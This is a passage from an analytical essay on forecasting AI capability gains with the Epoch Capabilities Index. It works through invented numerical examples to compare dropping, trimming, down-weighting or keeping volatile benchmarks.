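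A constant advantage of three points would not affect a forecast of gains, because it cancels when one level is subtracted from another. A growing advantage would distort the forecast. But a forecaster who left out every reported benchmark to be safe would lose GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified and keep WeirdML, whose trend did not show the acceleration seen in the ECI.

Finally, the models may really have improved that fast. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of ARC puzzles, rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026, according to OpenAI's own table for Astra for the later score. The capability gain this implies depends on the benchmark's slope. With a slope of 0.34, the rise implies a gain of 19 points in 16 months, which a frontier improving by a steady 14 points a year would produce. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, it would imply a gain of 31 points. In either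 case, if the improvement is real, excluding ARC-AGI-2 for its volatility would discard some of the progress that the forecaster is trying to predict.

### When dropping a benchmark lowers the noise

Suppose that a measure is the plain average of n benchmarks, and that the noise in their gains is independent, with variances that add up to S. The noise variance of the average gain is S/n². Dropping a benchmark with variance v leaves (S − v)/(n − 1)², so dropping it helps if

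(S − v)/(n − 1)² < S/n².

Rearranging gives

v > ((2n − 1)/n) × (S/n).

S/n is the mean variance, so removing a benchmark reduces the noise only if its variance is more than about twice the average. With ten benchmarks, the threshold is 1.9 times the average. Removing one that is only somewhat noisier than average increases the noise, because the remaining nine each count for a ninth instead of a tenth, which gives their own noise more weight.

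The table shows the noise variance of the average when nine benchmarks have a variance of 1. The last column weights each benchmark by the inverse of its variance, so a benchmark with a variance of 4 counts a quarter as much as the others.

| Variance of the tenth benchmark | Keep all ten | Drop the tenth | Inverse-variance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.111 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.105 |

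Dropping the tenth benchmark reduces the typical error (the square root of the variance) by only 8% in the first case and very slightly increases it in the second. Weighting does better in both cases, as it must when the variances are known, because a noisy measurement still contains some information.

Applying the rule to one benchmark at a time can give the wrong answer when several are volatile. In the invented index, suppose each of the six steady benchmarks has a noise variance of 1 and each of the four volatile ones has a noise variance of 4. The noise variance of the full average is then 0.220. Dropping one volatile benchmark raises it to 0.222, so a forecaster who tests them singly will keep all four, even though dropping all four would lower it to 0.167.

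The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent across benchmarks. If a developer's new harness raises scores on five benchmarks at once, removing one of them leaves most of the error.

A more serious obstacle is that nobody knows the variances, and few benchmarks last long enough to estimate them well. If two equally noisy benchmarks have normally distributed gains, and each variance is estimated from three gains, one estimate will be at least four times the other 40% of the time. With ten such benchmarks, the chance that at least one estimate exceeds 1.9 times the average estimate is about 95%. The rule would therefore almost always remove something, even when every removal makes the average noisier. One such mistake does little harm, since the noise variance rises only from 0.100 to 0.111.

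### When the volatile benchmark contains lasting progress

Now suppose that the tenth benchmark, besides being noisier, has a lasting pace 3 units a year higher than the others, where 1 unit is the standard deviation of a steady benchmark's noise. The true pace of the ten-benchmark average is then 0.3 units a year higher than that of the other nine. Dropping the tenth benchmark makes the estimate 0.3 units a year too low on average, which adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected squared error.

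| Method | Squared error, same lasting pace | Squared error, tenth faster by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ten | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Drop the tenth | 0.111 | 0.201 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.108 | 0.156 |

The order reverses, and keeping every benchmark now gives the best forecast. Dropping the tenth benchmark stops improving the forecast once its lasting pace differs from the others' by about 1.4 units in either direction. Weighting by variance hurts the forecast less than dropping the benchmark but still hurts it, because the weights depend only on noise, not on how much lasting progress a benchmark contains. The error from exclusion also has the same sign every year, so it accumulates over a longer horizon.

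In the invented index, the six steady benchmarks gained 8 points and the four volatile ones gained 18, so the headline gain was 12. Suppose the steady benchmarks gain 8 points again and the volatile ones repeat a share f of their extra 10 points. The next headline gain will then be 8 + 4f. The core forecast of 8 will be too low by 4f and the headline forecast of 12 too high by 4(1 − f), so the core forecast will be more accurate only if less than half of the extra gain repeats.

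The gap regression gives the best forecast, 8 + 4f, when a = 0 and b = 1 − f. The coefficient b is therefore the share of the volatile benchmarks' extra gain that disappears.

Volatility alone doesn't reveal f. If lasting differences in pace between benchmarks have a variance of τ², and noise has a variance of v, the share of a benchmark's extra gain that should repeat is, on average,

f = τ² / (τ² + v).

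Two benchmarks can have the same total variance, say 4, but differ in f, the share of it that comes from lasting differences. If lasting differences account for 3 of the 4, f is 0.75 and the benchmark should get nearly full weight in the forecast. If they account for only 1, f is 0.25 and leaving the benchmark out is better than giving it full weight. A forecaster could estimate f by checking whether benchmarks that gained more than the others in one year did so again the next. However, three gains per benchmark allow only two such comparisons, and a benchmark that jumps one year may hit its ceiling before it can jump again.

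Volatile benchmarks may also test the same skill. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with four abilities per model, including "Fluid Intelligence", which corresponds to abstract puzzles. Excluding every ARC-AGI test because its scores jump could remove most of the evidence about that ability. The core set would then be steadier partly because it measured less of what models can do.

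### Removal tests on real benchmarks

The closest thing to evidence from real data is a robustness check by Ho and colleagues. They randomly dropped a share of their benchmarks, refitted the index to the rest, and measured how fast capability had risen. Across 100 random selections, the median rate was 0.54 raw units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

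The past trend evidently doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. But the range, which corresponds to roughly 10 to 15 ECI points a year, is wide for a forecaster. Selections of benchmarks at opposite ends of it would give forecasts about five points apart after one year and ten after two. Some of that spread may come from the index's scale rather than the pace of progress, since refitting the index with fewer benchmarks can stretch or shrink the distances between models.

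This check can't show whether exclusion improves a forecast, because Ho and colleagues didn't compare any of the reduced indices with later data. They also removed benchmarks at random, steady and volatile alike, so averaging the results would hide any benefit from removing only the volatile ones. The random sets do provide a useful baseline, since a core set chosen for steadiness should forecast better than most random sets of the same size.

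A more targeted test would most likely appear in the work of Alexander Barry, who runs the ECI. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* lists his publications there up to November 2026, and none of the titles refers to a test of removing benchmarks. He doesn't mention one in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* either, where he describes his earlier work on the index. The closest work to such a test is the indices for mathematics and software engineering.

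Those indices do show how much the choice of benchmarks can matter for a single release. GPT-6 Astra, which led the general index in September 2026, set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A core set of software benchmarks would have shown no gain from GPT-6 Astra, even though the model raised the record on the general index.

Excluding benchmarks also leaves fewer scores for each model. The 179 models in Ho and colleagues' data had an average of 7.4 scores each. Dropping half of the benchmarks at random would reduce the average to 3.7, and many models would no longer meet the minimum of four scores. Lowering the minimum would bring them back, but Ho and colleagues found that this produced more outliers, with estimated capabilities much higher or lower than expected.

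### Dropping, trimming, down-weighting or keeping everything

A forecaster who distrusts a jump doesn't have to exclude the benchmark permanently. In an invented example, ten benchmarks have a lasting pace of about 8 points a year. In year 1, nine of them gain 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10 points, and the tenth, which has a history of volatility, gains 28. In year 2, the volatile benchmark gains nothing, the one that had gained 10 points gains 28, and the other eight repeat their year 1 gains.

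| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Always drop the volatile benchmark | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Trim the largest and smallest gain | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Give the volatile benchmark a quarter of the weight | 8.5 | 9.7 |

Permanent exclusion is exactly right in year 1 but the worst choice in year 2, when the surprise comes from a benchmark that had always been steady. Its main advantage is that the forecaster can name the excluded benchmarks in advance and nobody can change the list later. It is easiest to justify when there is a reason besides past swings to distrust a benchmark, such as a known fault in its answer key.

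Trimming, which works like the trimmed-mean measures of inflation, copes with both years because it doesn't require predicting where the next jump will occur. Its weakness is that frontier records can jump up but never fall. Suppose that every year two of the ten benchmarks, not always the same two, gain 28 points while the other eight gain 7. The headline measure rises by 11.2 points a year. Trimming the two largest and two smallest gains gives 7.0 every year because it removes the jumps, even though they are a regular part of AI progress. Trimming less from the top would correct this, as would the constant in the gap regression, but only while jumps stayed about as common and as large as before.

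Giving noisy benchmarks less weight wastes less information than removing them. Ho and colleagues suggest giving more weight to benchmarks that a user finds reliable, and the current ECI already does something similar automatically. Under its noise formula, a benchmark with twice the noise should have about a quarter of the influence on a model's estimated capability, if the slopes and scores are the same. This reduces the potential benefit of a core set, because the arithmetic for a plain average assumes that a noisy benchmark has full weight until someone removes it.

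Epoch AI's noise level, though, measures how far models' scores fall from the fitted curve, regardless of release date, which is not quite the same as the volatility that matters to a forecaster. If Claude models do well on a benchmark and others do badly, the noise level will be high even if the record rises steadily. A single release can also raise the record from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with a low noise level, as long as every model follows the curve.

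Badly estimated variances also distort weighting more than they distort exclusion. If one benchmark gains 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 points in three years, its estimated variance is 0.01. Alongside nine benchmarks with a variance of 1, it would receive 92% of the weight. Epoch AI's method guards against this by estimating a typical noise level from all the benchmarks together and pulling extreme estimates toward it. A forecaster who weights gains should do the same or cap each benchmark's weight.

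Keeping every benchmark requires no estimates and matches the measure being predicted. In the examples above, it makes the forecast only slightly worse when the volatile benchmark is pure noise, and better when some of the extra gain lasts. With only a few years of data, it is a reasonable default, provided the forecaster first deals with noise that has a known cause, for example by taking every ARC-AGI-3 score from the same harness.
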